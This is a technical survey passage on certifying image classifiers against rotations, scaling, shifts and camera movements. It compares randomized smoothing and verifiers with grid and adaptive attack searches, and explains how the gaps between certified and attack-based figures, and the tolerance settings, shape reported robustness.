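If the votes are close, the lower bound on the winner's share may fall below one half, and the program then abstains from answering. To answer with an error probability of 0.001, it needs at least 550 of 1,000 votes for one class, or about 50.5% of 100,000 votes. More votes therefore reduce abstentions, except when two classes are truly tied.

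Certified accuracy counts an abstention as a failure to certify and keeps the image in the denominator. Li and colleagues, for example, divide the number of images that are both correctly classified and certified by the total number tested. Other measures leave abstentions out. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) averages the certified radius over only the inputs that the classifier got right without abstaining. If 60 of 100 images are correctly classified and certified and the classifier abstains on 20, certified accuracy is 60%, but it would be 75% with the abstentions removed. A classifier could raise the second figure by abstaining on more of its difficult images.

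The program can also abstain on certified images. The certificate guarantees that the correct class would win an exact vote anywhere within the radius. Near the edge of the radius, however, it may win by very little, and the program, which only samples the votes, may then abstain. A search that counts every abstention as an error can therefore find "failures" on an image with a valid certificate, so the search and the certificate need the same rule for abstentions.

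For tasks with many outputs per image, the program can decide separately for each output whether to certify it or abstain. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes this for image segmentation, which labels every pixel, with smoothing certifying the parts predicted with confidence and abstaining on the rest.

### Why two rotations don't add up

Rotating an image by 15° twice gives a slightly more blurred picture than rotating it by 30° once. Each rotation computes new pixel values by bilinear interpolation, so the second rotation averages values that are already averages.

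The proof for brightness assumes that the attack only moves the centre of the bell curve. Rotation and scaling break this assumption. If an attacker rotates an image by 15° and the smoothed classifier then rotates it by random angles, the base classifier receives images that have been interpolated twice. None of these images appeared in the vote on the original image, so that vote doesn't limit how many of them the base classifier misclassifies.

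Li and colleagues treat shifts by whole pixels as additive with reflection padding but not with black padding. With black padding, a program can instead test every shift, because there are only finitely many.

Voting over rotations can still help in practice. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) first tried it without correcting for interpolation, so the result had no certificate. On CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 30 degrees, with the worst of 100 random angles chosen against the base classifier, accuracy rose from 26% for that classifier to 85% for the vote. An attack on the vote itself might have lowered the vote's accuracy further.

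### Fischer and colleagues: a limit on the interpolation error

To get a certificate, Fischer and colleagues compare an image rotated by $\gamma$ and then by $\beta$ with the same image rotated once by $\beta+\gamma$. They measure the Euclidean distance between the two, the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences, and look for a number $E$ that it seldom exceeds. If the base classifier gave the same answer for any two images within a distance of $E$, the extra interpolation would no longer matter and the argument for brightness would apply.

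An ordinary network is not guaranteed to be robust within distance $E$, so the method smooths it over pixel noise. For each random rotation of the image, the network classifies thousands of noisy copies, and an inner vote, which must be robust within distance $E$, combines the results. An outer vote then combines the inner votes across all the rotations. With 200 rotations and 10,000 noisy copies of each, a single MNIST digit requires two million runs of the network, plus the runs used to guess the winning class.

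The outer vote certifies fewer images when it uses too few rotations. On CIFAR-10, Fischer and colleagues certified 19% of images for rotations up to 30° with 50 rotations per image, and 25% with 200. The noise on the angle had a standard deviation of 30°, so certifying 30° required a lower bound of at least 84% on the correct class's share. At their error probability, this takes 49 of 50 votes, but only about 182 of 200. Increasing the number of rotations from 50 to 200 raised the average time per image from 90 to 351 seconds.

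The certificate's guarantee depends on how they obtain $E$. For a distribution-level guarantee, they choose $E$ using training images and then estimate how often it holds for new ones. On CIFAR-10, they used $E = 0.55$, which held for at least 99% of images, so a certificate for a random new image is valid with at least that probability, apart from sampling error. They can also estimate $E$ separately for each test image, which gives smaller values (0.34 on average for CIFAR-10). The certified accuracy then only describes what to expect on similar images and doesn't provide a certificate for a new input.

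A per-image guarantee is harder because a deployed system may receive an image that someone has already rotated, and it never sees the original. This isn't a problem with pixel noise, because a certificate of radius $r$ around the noisy image also covers the original if the two are within distance $r$ of each other. The same reasoning fails for rotation because rotating the image back doesn't restore the original. Fischer and colleagues therefore compute the range of values that each pixel of the unknown original could have had, and derive $E$ from these ranges. In their test on MNIST digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, the smoothed classifier got 82% of the rotated digits right, and for 81% they could certify that the original would receive the same class.

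On ImageNet, finding the largest interpolation error over all the angles an attacker could choose took too much computation, so the researchers used the largest error at ten random angles. They state that the resulting figures, such as 16% for rotations up to 30 degrees, hold only against random attacks. The figures are therefore not certified for the whole range of angles.

A certified figure also depends on correct code. Fischer and colleagues revised their published results after Li and colleagues pointed out a bug. Li and colleagues also thank another researcher for finding a bug in their own first implementation.

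### TSS: votes at sampled angles

Li and colleagues don't vote over rotations at all. Their method for rotation smooths the classifier over pixel noise only, and then covers the range of angles in four steps:

1. Choose $N$ evenly spaced angles and rotate the original image by each.
2. Compute an upper limit $M$ on the distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest of these $N$ images.
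3. At each of the $N$ angles, take a vote over noisy copies and compute the certified radius for pixel noise.
4. Certify the image if the vote gives the correct class at all $N$ angles and the smallest radius, $R$, is greater than $M$.

Any rotated image is then close enough to one of the sampled images to receive the same class. A grid search would need a slope limit to prove this, but here the vote gives the distance the pixels can move without changing the class. Each rotated image is a single rotation of the original, so the problem of two successive rotations doesn't arise.

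The second step is the difficult one because $M$ has to account for infinitely many angles. Li and colleagues place a finer set of angles between each pair of neighbouring sampled angles. At each fine angle, they measure the rotated image's squared distance to the sampled images on both sides. The Lipschitz constant they derive for this squared distance depends only on the image and on how fast pixels move during the rotation. Between two neighbouring fine angles, the squared distance can exceed the average of its two measured values by at most an amount proportional to this constant times the fine spacing.

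The two levels save a great deal of computation because only the sampled angles need a vote. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 556 sampled angles and 200 fine angles per gap, or about 110,000 fine steps in total. Measuring distances doesn't require the network and took less than two seconds per image on average. Voting uses up to 10,000 noisy copies at each sampled angle, which could still mean 5.6 million runs of the network per image. To reduce this number, the program stops voting at an angle once its radius is certain to exceed $M$, and stops processing the image at the first angle that fails.

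Li and colleagues also black out everything outside the largest centred circle before classification, so corner padding doesn't affect their results.

### Certified and attack results for the same TSS models

In 2021, Li and colleagues reported results on 500 test images per dataset, with an error probability of 0.001. They attacked each smoothed classifier with random parameters and with two adaptive attacks, one of which used gradients. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy under whichever adaptive attack lowered it more.

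| Perturbation set | Dataset | Certified | Random attack | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 50° | MNIST | 97.4% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Rotation up to 10° | CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 76.6% | 76.4% |
| Rotation up to 30° | CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 69.2% | 69.4% |
| Rotation up to 30° | ImageNet | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| Scaling up to 30% | ImageNet | 26.4% | 37.4% | 36.4% |
| Brightness up to 40% | ImageNet | 70.0% | 70.4% | 70.4% |
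| Shift up to 100 pixels | ImageNet | 50.0% | 69.2% | 69.2% |

For ImageNet rotations, the certified accuracy is 30.4% and the search gives 37.8%. The gap of 7.4 percentage points represents 37 of the 500 images, which were neither certified nor misclassified during the search. A finer search might find failures among them. On CIFAR-10 with rotations up to 30 degrees, the adaptive attacks found one fewer failure than the random attack, so the random attack's 69.2% is the tighter upper bound.

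The smoothed classifier used to certify robustness to rotation on ImageNet classified only 46.2% of unrotated images correctly, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. The ordinary network got 37.0% right under the adaptive attacks, almost as many as the smoothed one, and 40.0% under the random attack, slightly more than the smoothed one. Smoothing hardly changed the measured accuracy under attack, but it made a proof of robustness possible for 30.4% of the images.

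The noise level strongly affects this result. Reducing the standard deviation of the pixel noise from 0.5 to 0.25 raised accuracy on unrotated images to 55.6% but lowered the certified figure to 9.8%. Increasing it from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered both, to 32.2% and 20.0% respectively. Each noise level had its own trained network, so the comparison reflects differences in training as well as in the vote.

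### General Lipschitz: a numerical bound for transformations that compose

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) gives a certificate for combinations of transformations that have no convenient formula, such as a change of contrast followed by a shift. The method computes how fast the smoothed classifier's score for the correct class can fall as the parameters change. For a given score, it searches for the base classifier whose smoothed score falls fastest. It requires that two successive transformations equal a single one with other parameters, so it doesn't cover rotation.

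On 500 ImageNet photographs, they compared it with their own runs of TSS:

| Perturbation set | General Lipschitz | TSS |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness up to 40% | 69% | 68% |
| Blur | 59% | 59% |
| Contrast and brightness up to 40% | 62% | 59% |
| Shift up to 56 pixels in each direction | 49% | 28% |
| Brightness up to 20% and the same shifts | 46% | 2% |

The 28% for TSS is surprisingly low. The largest shift in this test, 56 pixels both sideways and vertically, moves the image 79 pixels, so Li and colleagues had already certified 50.0% of ImageNet images against a set of perturbations that includes every shift tested here. But they used 100,000 votes per image and a different noise level, while Korzh and colleagues used 1,000 votes and trained their own networks. These differences may partly explain the 21-point lead.

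The new certificates also lack an upper limit on numerical error, which a strict certificate would need. Korzh and colleagues use a rigorous confidence bound for the votes, but they estimate the steepest fall from random samples and interpolate between parameter values. They acknowledge that this introduces numerical errors and show that the estimates change little with more samples, which makes large errors unlikely.

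### Smoothing research in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, TSS certified 97.4% of 500 MNIST digits for rotations up to 50 degrees. Cohen and colleagues used Super-DeepG to certify 98% of 100 MNIST digits for rotations up to 30 degrees. The networks differ, and only Super-DeepG's certificates hold with certainty, so the two percentages can't be used to rank the methods.

Fischer and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use smoothing against pixel noise as a component of their rotation certificates, and several recent works improve this kind of smoothing. Fischer and colleagues expected any such progress to improve their method directly. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tightens the confidence bounds used in the formula that includes the runner-up class. This formula needs bounds for several classes, and the standard approach divides the permitted error probability among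 all classes, of which ImageNet has 1,000. The new method typically divides it among the equivalent of three to five classes, which gives tighter bounds without extra runs of the network.

Other researchers try to reduce the number of samples. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), some programs stop sampling as soon as an image reaches the required radius, and others take fewer samples but certify a slightly smaller radius.

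Smoothing is also used beyond image classifiers. *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) applies it to programs that check images for a hidden watermark, adding noise to the six parameters that describe how an image is shifted, rotated, scaled and slanted. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses it to detect attacks on computer networks. There, accuracy under attack exceeded certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, which the paper attributes to the cautious confidence bound from only 200 votes. But the attacks were designed against a different model and then tried on the smoothed one, so part of the gap may come from weak attacks.

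## Why a certified figure falls below a grid-search figure

One of Maleki and Adibi's MNIST networks kept 90% accuracy under an attack with pixel noise of up to 0.1, but the faster of their two verifiers certified only 42% of the digits. The 48% in between are undecided inputs. With $C$, $R$ and $S$ again standing for the certified images, the truly robust images and the images that survive a search, the gap is

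$$\frac{|S|-|C|}{n} \;=\; \frac{|S|-|R|}{n} \;+\; \frac{|R|-|C|}{n}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the share of images with missed failures, and the second is the share of robust images without a proof. The formula is the same for a grid search. A proof can be missing for several reasons:

| Cause | What goes wrong | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Loose relaxation | the proof has to cover images that no transformation produces, or neuron outputs that can't occur | use tighter limits, or split cases for uncertain neurons |
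| Coarse intervals | one pair of lines has to enclose a pixel's value over too wide a range of angles | use smaller intervals |
| Timeouts | the program runs out of time or memory, or its solver doesn't converge | allow more time, or use a cheaper method |
| Statistical confidence | with randomized smoothing, a small sample of votes gives a cautious lower bound | take more votes |

Coarse intervals lower the certified figure by loosening the relaxation. They have their own row because the interval size can be changed without changing the method. The number of votes can also affect the figure, as in Fischer and colleagues' tests with 50 and 200 rotations per image.

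### A procedure for attributing the gap

The way to find out which part of a gap is which is to refine the search and the certificate, and see which figure moves:

1. List the undecided images individually, since the totals don't show which images they are.
2. Refine the search on these images. Add grid points between the old ones, draw random parameters, and try the angles in any counterexamples from the verifier. Images with a failure leave the list, and the search figure falls.
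3. Refine the certificate on the images that are left, changing one setting at a time. Images with a proof leave the list, and the certified figure rises.
4. Report the rest as undecided.

If $S'$ and $C'$ are the surviving and certified images after refinement, the original gap has three parts:

$$|S|-|C| \;=\; \big(|S|-|S'|\big) + \big(|S'|-|C'|\big) + \big(|C'|-|C|\big).$$

A slower verifier can sort the images in the gap between the two figures into those where it finds a failure that the grid search missed, those it proves robust, and those it leaves undecided. For the MNIST network above, a slower verifier raised the certified figure from 42% to 88%. At least 46 of the 48 percentage points in the gap were therefore robust images that had lacked a proof, and the other 2 points remain undecided.

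Steps 2 and 3 apply only to the undecided images, which reduces computing time. Maleki and Adibi automate the third step by running a fast verifier first and a slower one only on the remaining inputs. An image counts as certified if any sound verifier proves it robust, so the combined figure is at least as high as the best single verifier's figure. On this network, the combination reduced the average time per digit from 329 to 191 minutes.

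In randomized smoothing, each new attempt to certify an image is another chance of a false certificate, so the experimenter has to divide the permitted error probability among the attempts.

If a figure doesn't move, that may only mean that the refinement was the wrong one. The CIFAR-10 results below contain an example.

### MNIST rotations: a gap made entirely of missing proofs

Cohen and colleagues tested Super-DeepG on 100 MNIST digits with rotations up to 30°. It certified 86 digits with 6° intervals and all 98 correctly classified digits with 1° intervals.

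Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so no search figure is needed here. The 12 digits that Super-DeepG could certify only with the smaller intervals were all robust, so the 12-point gap came from loose bounds.

The 12 points are harder to divide between the relaxation and the intervals. PWL, which encloses each pixel's curve with several lines and uses a more exact network verifier, certified 91 digits with 6° intervals. So a tighter relaxation would have been enough to certify at least five of the 12 digits, while smaller intervals were enough for all of them. The contributions overlap, so the number of points attributed to each depends on which change the experimenter makes first.

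The number of cells used for the slope correction hardly affected the certified figure. With 1° intervals, the figure stayed at 98% when Cohen and colleagues reduced the number of cells from 14,500 to 250.

The same reasoning limits the number of undecided images in their other tests, each on 100 images:

| Perturbation set | Clean | DeepG | Super-DeepG | Undecided at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
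| MNIST, scaling up to 2% | 100% | 98% | 99% | 1 |
| MNIST, shear up to 2% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 0 |
| MNIST, shifts up to 1 pixel | 99% | 98% | 98% | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 1% | 79% | 69% | 75% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, shear up to 2% | 72% | 69% | 69% | 3 |

For CIFAR-10 scaling, DeepG failed to certify ten correctly classified images. At least six of them were robust, since Super-DeepG certified six more images with the same interval size. For CIFAR-10 rotation, true robust accuracy on these images is between 65% and 74%. A grid search on the nine undecided images could narrow this range with little compute. A spacing of 0.1° would require 201 copies of each image, or about 1,800 runs of the network.

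### CIFAR-10 rotations: a certified figure that levels off too low

Cohen and colleagues also ran the Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) on the CIFAR-10 network from the rotation test. They made its intervals ten times smaller at each step:

| Verifier | Interval size | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 0.002° | 6% | 0.57 |
| FGV | 0.0002° | 19% | 5.39 |
| FGV | 0.00002° | 23% | 44.4 |
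| FGV | 0.000002° | 23% | 443 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 65% | 1.90 |

The last refinement made FGV ten times slower and certified no additional images. Super-DeepG certified 65% of the 100 images, so at least 42 of the images that FGV couldn't certify are robust. The lack of progress from FGV's last refinement therefore doesn't show that the remaining images fail at some angle.

A plateau therefore reflects the verifier more than the network. How far it lies below the true figure also varies. On the MNIST network, FGV levelled off at 70%, compared with 98% for Super-DeepG. On a network for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, FGV certified 35% for scaling and 47% for shear, compared with 36% and 48% for Super-DeepG. For rotations up to 5 degrees on that network, FGV certified 10% and ran out of memory with even smaller intervals, while Super-DeepG certified 18%.

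### GeoRobust's tables: refining the search

Wang and colleagues examined the gap by running a finer grid search on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Li and colleagues had trained for TSS. Their grid had 2,000 points, spaced 0.03° apart for rotations up to 30°.

| Perturbation set | Survived TSS attack | Survived finer grid | Certified by TSS | Attack minus grid | Grid minus certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
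| MNIST, rotation up to 50° | 98.2% | 98.2% | 97.4% | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| MNIST, scaling up to 30% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.2% | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 76.4% | 74.8% | 70.6% | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30° | 69.4% | 66.4% | 63.6% | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 30% | 67.0% | 63.4% | 58.8% | 3.6 | 4.6 |

For CIFAR-10 rotations up to 30 degrees, the gap between the attack and the certificate is 5.8 points, or 29 of 500 images. If the finer grid's results are taken at face value, it found failures on 15 of them, so about half of the gap came from the weak attack. The other 14 would remain undecided.

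This subtraction is valid only if all three figures are for the same classifier. One reason to doubt this is that Wang and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 81.2% for the 30-degree rotation network, whereas Li and colleagues had reported 82.6%. The difference corresponds to seven images, about half the number in either part of the gap.

The second problem is that a TSS certificate covers the vote over many noisy copies of an image. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether their grid tested this vote or the network alone, but their running times suggest the latter. GeoRobust took an average of 0.72 seconds per CIFAR-10 image to make about 244 measurements. If each measurement had been a vote over even 1,000 noisy copies, GeoRobust would have had to run a 101-layer network about 340,000 times per second, which is hardly plausible on a single graphics card. It probably tested the network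 without a full vote, and the grid probably did too. In that case, the drop from 69.4% to 66.4% may reflect the difference between the network and the vote as well as the finer search.

The split into 3.0 and 2.8 points is therefore tentative. Running the fine grid on the 29 undecided images, with the same vote that TSS certified, could check it. For ImageNet, the networks reached 20.8% and 26.6% clean accuracy instead of 46.2% and 50.8%, a mismatch large enough that Wang and colleagues left them out of the comparison.

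The original table also has columns for other verifiers, whose figures come from earlier papers and other networks. For CIFAR-10 rotations up to 30 degrees, it lists DeepG at 10.6% and the method of Fischer and colleagues at 22%. DeepG was run on a different network from the one the grid tested, so the 55.8-point difference between its 10.6% and the grid's 66.4% doesn't measure how many proofs DeepG failed to find.

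GeoRobust's column agrees with the grid in all five rows. If its lower bounds were valid, true robust accuracy for the 30-degree test would be exactly 66.4%, and the remaining 2.8 points would be due entirely to missing proofs. But the bounds are only estimates, so the agreement doesn't prove that the 14 undecided images are robust.

### GeoRobust on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet50, a common image classifier, with 74% clean accuracy. They allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees, scaling of up to 10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels.

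| Transformations | GeoRobust | Random search | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Scaling | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Shift | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| Rotation and scaling | 54% | 56% | 56% |
| Rotation and shift | 46% | 51% | 49% |
| Scaling and shift | 57% | 60% | 57% |
| All three | 46% | 49% | 46% |

(Another table in the same paper gives 59% for random search with shifts.)

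With all three transformations, random search made 8,000 measurements per image and grid search made 100,000. On the same network and images, a lower search figure is always closer to the truth, so the three-point gap between their figures consists of missed failures. GeoRobust gave the same 46% as grid search after about 1,300 measurements, which took 4.5 seconds compared with 251 for the grid.

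For rotation and shift, GeoRobust's 46% is below the grid's 49%, but the gap doesn't prove that the grid missed failures. GeoRobust may exclude an image from the 46% because it found a real failure or because its estimated lower bound turned negative without one.

A separate comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers, with all three transformations, reports the two outcomes separately. These are six of them:

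| Classifier | Clean | No failure found | Estimated bound positive | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% | 1.6 |
| Inception v3 | 73.6% | 28.2% | 24.2% | 4.0 |
| ResNet50 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% | 22.9 |
| ResNet101 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% | 6.0 |
| Swin | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% | 21.4 |
| Large BEiT | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% | 7.4 |

ResNet50 and ResNet101 are almost equal in the table's column for failures found, but their estimated bounds differ by 17 points. The estimates don't show which comparison is right. They can even fall during the search, because GeoRobust lowers its bound whenever it finds a steeper slope, whereas a valid lower bound would never need to be lowered.

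For ResNet50, this table rigorously establishes only that robust accuracy on the test images is at most 54.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude from the comparison that larger and especially deeper networks tend to be more robust. Applying that conclusion to true robust accuracy assumes that the search was about equally thorough on every network.

### Camera movements: does 0% certified mean 0% robust?

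When a camera moves, a flat object such as a traffic sign changes shape in the picture. The mathematical description of this change is called a homography. Durand and colleagues, in their study of May 2026, extended PWL to homographies and used the verifier VENUS to certify networks against six kinds of camera movement. The networks came from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between verifiers. With 100 images per dataset, the certified figures were as follows:

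| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways), 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (turning up or down), 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (turning left or right), 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Moving forward, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Moving sideways, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Moving vertically, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

For yaw on MNIST, the figure depended strongly on the maximum angle:

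| Maximum yaw | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Durand and colleagues conclude that the networks have systematic weaknesses and can be highly vulnerable to camera movements. The certified figures alone don't support this, because they are only lower bounds on robust accuracy. If the certified figure is 0%, the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to the clean accuracy.

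Loose bounds appear to account for part of the decline with angle. True robust accuracy falls as the range grows, but wider ranges also loosen the bounds, which makes the proof harder. In a test with plain rotations, increasing the range from 5° to 20° made the area between the lower and upper limits of the MNIST pixels about nine times as large. The range was only four times as wide, so the average distance between the limits more than doubled. Durand and colleagues mention the usual remedy, splitting the range into smaller intervals, but apparently didn't apply it in these tests.

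The result for roll can be roughly compared with Super-DeepG's result for rotation, because under the study's assumptions roll is exactly a rotation of the picture. The certified figure for roll on MNIST was 61% for a range of only 5°. Super-DeepG certified 98% for a range of 60°, with the range split into 1° intervals. The networks differ, so this doesn't prove that the 61% is too low, but splitting the range for roll would be an obvious thing to try.

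Durand and colleagues say the figures for roll and sideways movement are higher because these cause simple changes, a rotation and a shear, which training often includes. That doesn't explain the result for vertical movement, which by their own formulas simply stretches or compresses the image in one direction, yet only 24% of CIFAR-10 images got a certificate for it.

The traffic-sign tests covered 600 cases, pairing each of 100 images with six movements. VENUS timed out in 178 of them, so timeouts can explain a missing certificate in at most 30% of cases. VENUS is complete for the relaxed problem, so in the other uncertified cases where the sign was correctly classified, it should have found a counterexample within the relaxation. Some of these counterexamples may be spurious.

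Durand and colleagues also cite earlier competition results, including those of VNN-COMP 2025, as evidence that the traffic-sign networks are not robust even to pixel noise. This makes real failures under camera movement more plausible, although a network that is fragile to one kind of change can be fairly robust to another.

The last case in the study is a classifier that tells a pilot whether a runway is visible. It had no robustness training. The verifier certified 16% of the test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree, which Durand and colleagues call limited robustness. Here too, the remaining 84% and 99% are a mix, in unknown proportions, of images on which the classifier fails and images on which it is robust but the verifier could not prove it.

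A grid search could largely show whether the uncertified images reflect real weaknesses or loose bounds. Every test varies only one parameter, so covering a range of 5° at a spacing of 0.1° takes 51 copies per image, or 5,100 for 100 images. Each misclassified copy would confirm a weakness. If there were few, loose bounds would be the more likely explanation, and the next step would be to try smaller intervals.

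### Pixel noise: where the figures meet and where they don't

For pixel noise, Maleki and Adibi ran their linear and semidefinite verifiers on two MNIST networks with the same architecture. One network was trained for robustness using a linear bound, the other using a semidefinite bound.

| Network's training | Maximum noise | Survived attack | Linear verifier | Semidefinite verifier | Either verifier |
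|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1 | 88% | 82% | 88% | 88% |
| Semidefinite | 0.1 | 90% | 42% | 88% | 88% |
| Semidefinite | 0.25 | 48% | 14% | 22% | 36% |

In the first row, the attack and semidefinite figures are equal, so the six-point gap between the attack and linear-verifier figures comes entirely from robust inputs that the linear verifier failed to certify.

In the last row, the verifiers certified largely different digits. In theory, the semidefinite verifier is tighter and should have certified every digit that the linear one did, but its solver failed to converge for some digits. The combined figure shows that at least 14% of the digits were robust even though the semidefinite verifier did not certify them. These failures account for at least 14 of the 26 points between its 22% and the attack's 48%, and the other 12 points remain undecided.

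Small changes to a relaxation can greatly change the certified figure. Maleki and Adibi removed constraints from the semidefinite verifier one group at a time. Removing two of them left the certified figure at 88% and cut the average time per digit from 329 to 152 minutes. When they also removed the rule that the output of a ReLU neuron can't be negative, the figure fell by 46 points to 42%.

A digit can also fail certification because of a single wrong class. For one image of an 8, a looser version of the verifier proved that eight of the nine wrong classes could never outscore the 8. For the remaining class, 2, the lower bound on the 8's score minus the 2's score was −0.04, so the verifier could not rule out a 2. With the full set of constraints, this bound was 0.18, which completed the proof.

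### How training for certifiability changes the gap

Certified training narrows the gap by including the verifier's bounds in the error that training reduces, as Certified Geometric Training does with FGV's bounds. Training can reduce this error by making the network more robust, but also by making it easier to analyse, for instance by leaving fewer neurons whose sign is uncertain within an interval.

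Results from Maleki and Adibi's two networks help distinguish these two effects. At a noise level of 0.1, both networks had a true robust accuracy between 88% and 90%, but the linear verifier certified 82% of digits on the network trained with a linear bound and 42% on the other. So almost all of this 40-point advantage came from easier proofs. At a noise level of 0.25, the network trained with a linear bound was also truly more robust, with 78% of digits certified, while the other network's robust accuracy can't exceed 48%.

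The choice of verifier can therefore bias a comparison between networks. On CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, FGV certified 63.2% of images on a network trained for it and 23% on a network of the same architecture trained to resist pixel noise. Super-DeepG certified 65% on the second network, so the apparent benefit of certified training was mostly due to FGV's loose bounds. Super-DeepG certified 63.1% on the network trained for FGV, but it might certify more with smaller intervals, because Cohen and colleagues had chosen the interval size to match FGV's result.

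The restriction to easily provable networks can cost clean accuracy, because a network that fits the photographs better may be harder to bound. A clean measurement of this cost would compare two networks that differ only in whether their training included the verifier's bounds. Cohen and colleagues' results for TinyImageNet aren't such a comparison, but they suggest how large the cost might be. The certified figures are from Super-DeepG:

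| Perturbation set | Trained for FGV: clean | Trained for FGV: certified | No geometric training: clean | No geometric training: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 5° | 26.0% | 13.0% | 59% | 18% |
| Scaling up to 2% | 26.1% | 15.9% | 59% | 36% |
| Shear up to 2% | 27.3% | 19.4% | 59% | 48% |

The networks come from different projects, and the tests used 10,000 images for the networks trained for FGV but 100 for the other, so the 33-point difference in clean accuracy can't be attributed to certified training alone. On CIFAR-10, the network trained for FGV had the higher clean accuracy, 80.5% compared with 74%, but the other network had been trained against pixel noise, which can also reduce accuracy.

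For rotation on TinyImageNet, the gap between clean and certified accuracy was 13 points with certified training and 41 points without geometric training. A smaller gap makes robust accuracy easier to measure, but the network without geometric training had higher certified accuracy for all three transformations.

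## How tolerance settings change the reported figures

Two teams that run the same search and verifier on the same network can publish different figures if they choose different tolerances. "Tolerance" has four meanings in this field. An output tolerance is the error an output may have before it counts as wrong, such as two degrees of steering angle. An accepted failure rate lets an input count as robust even if a small share of the perturbations fail. A stopping tolerance sets how precise a calculation must be before the program stops it. A numerical tolerance settles cases where the margin is so close to zero that rounding could change its sign.

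The output tolerance and the accepted failure rate are part of the definition of robustness, so increasing either one can raise true robust accuracy. The stopping tolerance affects only how close the measured figures come to true robust accuracy.

### Output tolerance: how large an error counts as a failure

A classifier's prediction is right or wrong, but a network that steers a car is nearly always off by some amount, so someone has to choose the largest acceptable error, the tolerance $t$. Let $W$ be the largest error the network makes on any rotated version of an image. The image is robust at tolerance $t$ if $W \le t$.

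A search gives the largest error it found, $M$, and a verifier gives a proven upper bound, $U$, so that $M \le W \le U$. The search figure is the share of images with $M \le t$, and the certified figure is the share with $U \le t$. The gap is the share of images that meet the first condition but not the second:

$$\text{gap}(t) = \frac{\text{number of images with } M \le t < U}{\text{number of images}}.$$

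Suppose a steering network gives these results on five camera images:

| Image | Largest error found, $M$ | Proven upper bound, $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1° | 2° |
| B | 2° | 6° |
| C | 3° | 8° |
| D | 4° | 9° |
| E | 7° | 12° |

The reported figures then depend on $t$ as follows:

| Tolerance $t$ | Search figure | Certified figure | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 2° | 40% | 20% | 20 |
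| 5° | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| 8° | 100% | 60% | 40 |
| 12° | 100% | 100% | 0 |

At a tolerance of 0.5°, the search finds an error above the tolerance on every image, and at 12° the verifier proves that the error stays within the tolerance on every image. The gap between their figures is widest in between, where most of the errors found are below the tolerance and most of the proven bounds are above it. A paper that reported only the result at 12° would make the verifier look perfect, although its bounds are up to 5° above the errors found.

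Each image contributes to the gap at every tolerance from its $M$ up to its $U$, a stretch of length $U - M$. The area under the plot of the gap against $t$ is therefore the average of $U - M$ over all images. Here that area is 4°, so the gap averages 33 points over tolerances from 0° to 12°. Unlike the gap at a single tolerance, this average doesn't depend on which tolerance someone chose.

### What the steering experiment implies at several tolerances

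For their steering test, Yang and colleagues used photographs from a public self-driving dataset, cropped and shrunk to 66 × 200 pixels. They split the rotations from −2° to 2° into 4,000 intervals of 0.001°. For each interval, FGV computed a range of possible steering angles. The certified range for a photograph is the smallest range that contains all 4,000 of its computed ranges.

After certified training, the network's average error was 5.36° without rotation, and its average certified error was 8.05°. The certified error appears to be $U$, the distance from the correct steering angle to the far end of the certified range. This is consistent with the ranges' average width of 5.43°, since a range that wide, centered on a prediction that is off by 5.36°, extends to about 8.08° from the correct angle.

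Yang and colleagues don't report what share of photographs they could certify at any particular tolerance. But the average $U$ of 8.05° sets a minimum for this share, because errors can't be negative. If more than half of the photographs had a $U$ above 16.1°, the average would exceed 8.05°, so at least half are certified at a tolerance of 16.1°. In general, at most a share $8.05/t$ can have a $U$ above $t$, and the rest are certified at that tolerance.

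| Tolerance | Certified, certified training | Certified, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | no lower limit above 0% | 0% |
| 10° | at least 19% | 0% |
| 20° | at least 59% | 0% |
| 40° | at least 79% | 0% |

The actual shares for the network with certified training may be much higher. The zeros for the network with ordinary training are exact, because its certified range always ran from −90° to 90°. At least one end of that range is 90° or more from the correct angle, so no photograph can be certified at any tolerance below 90°.

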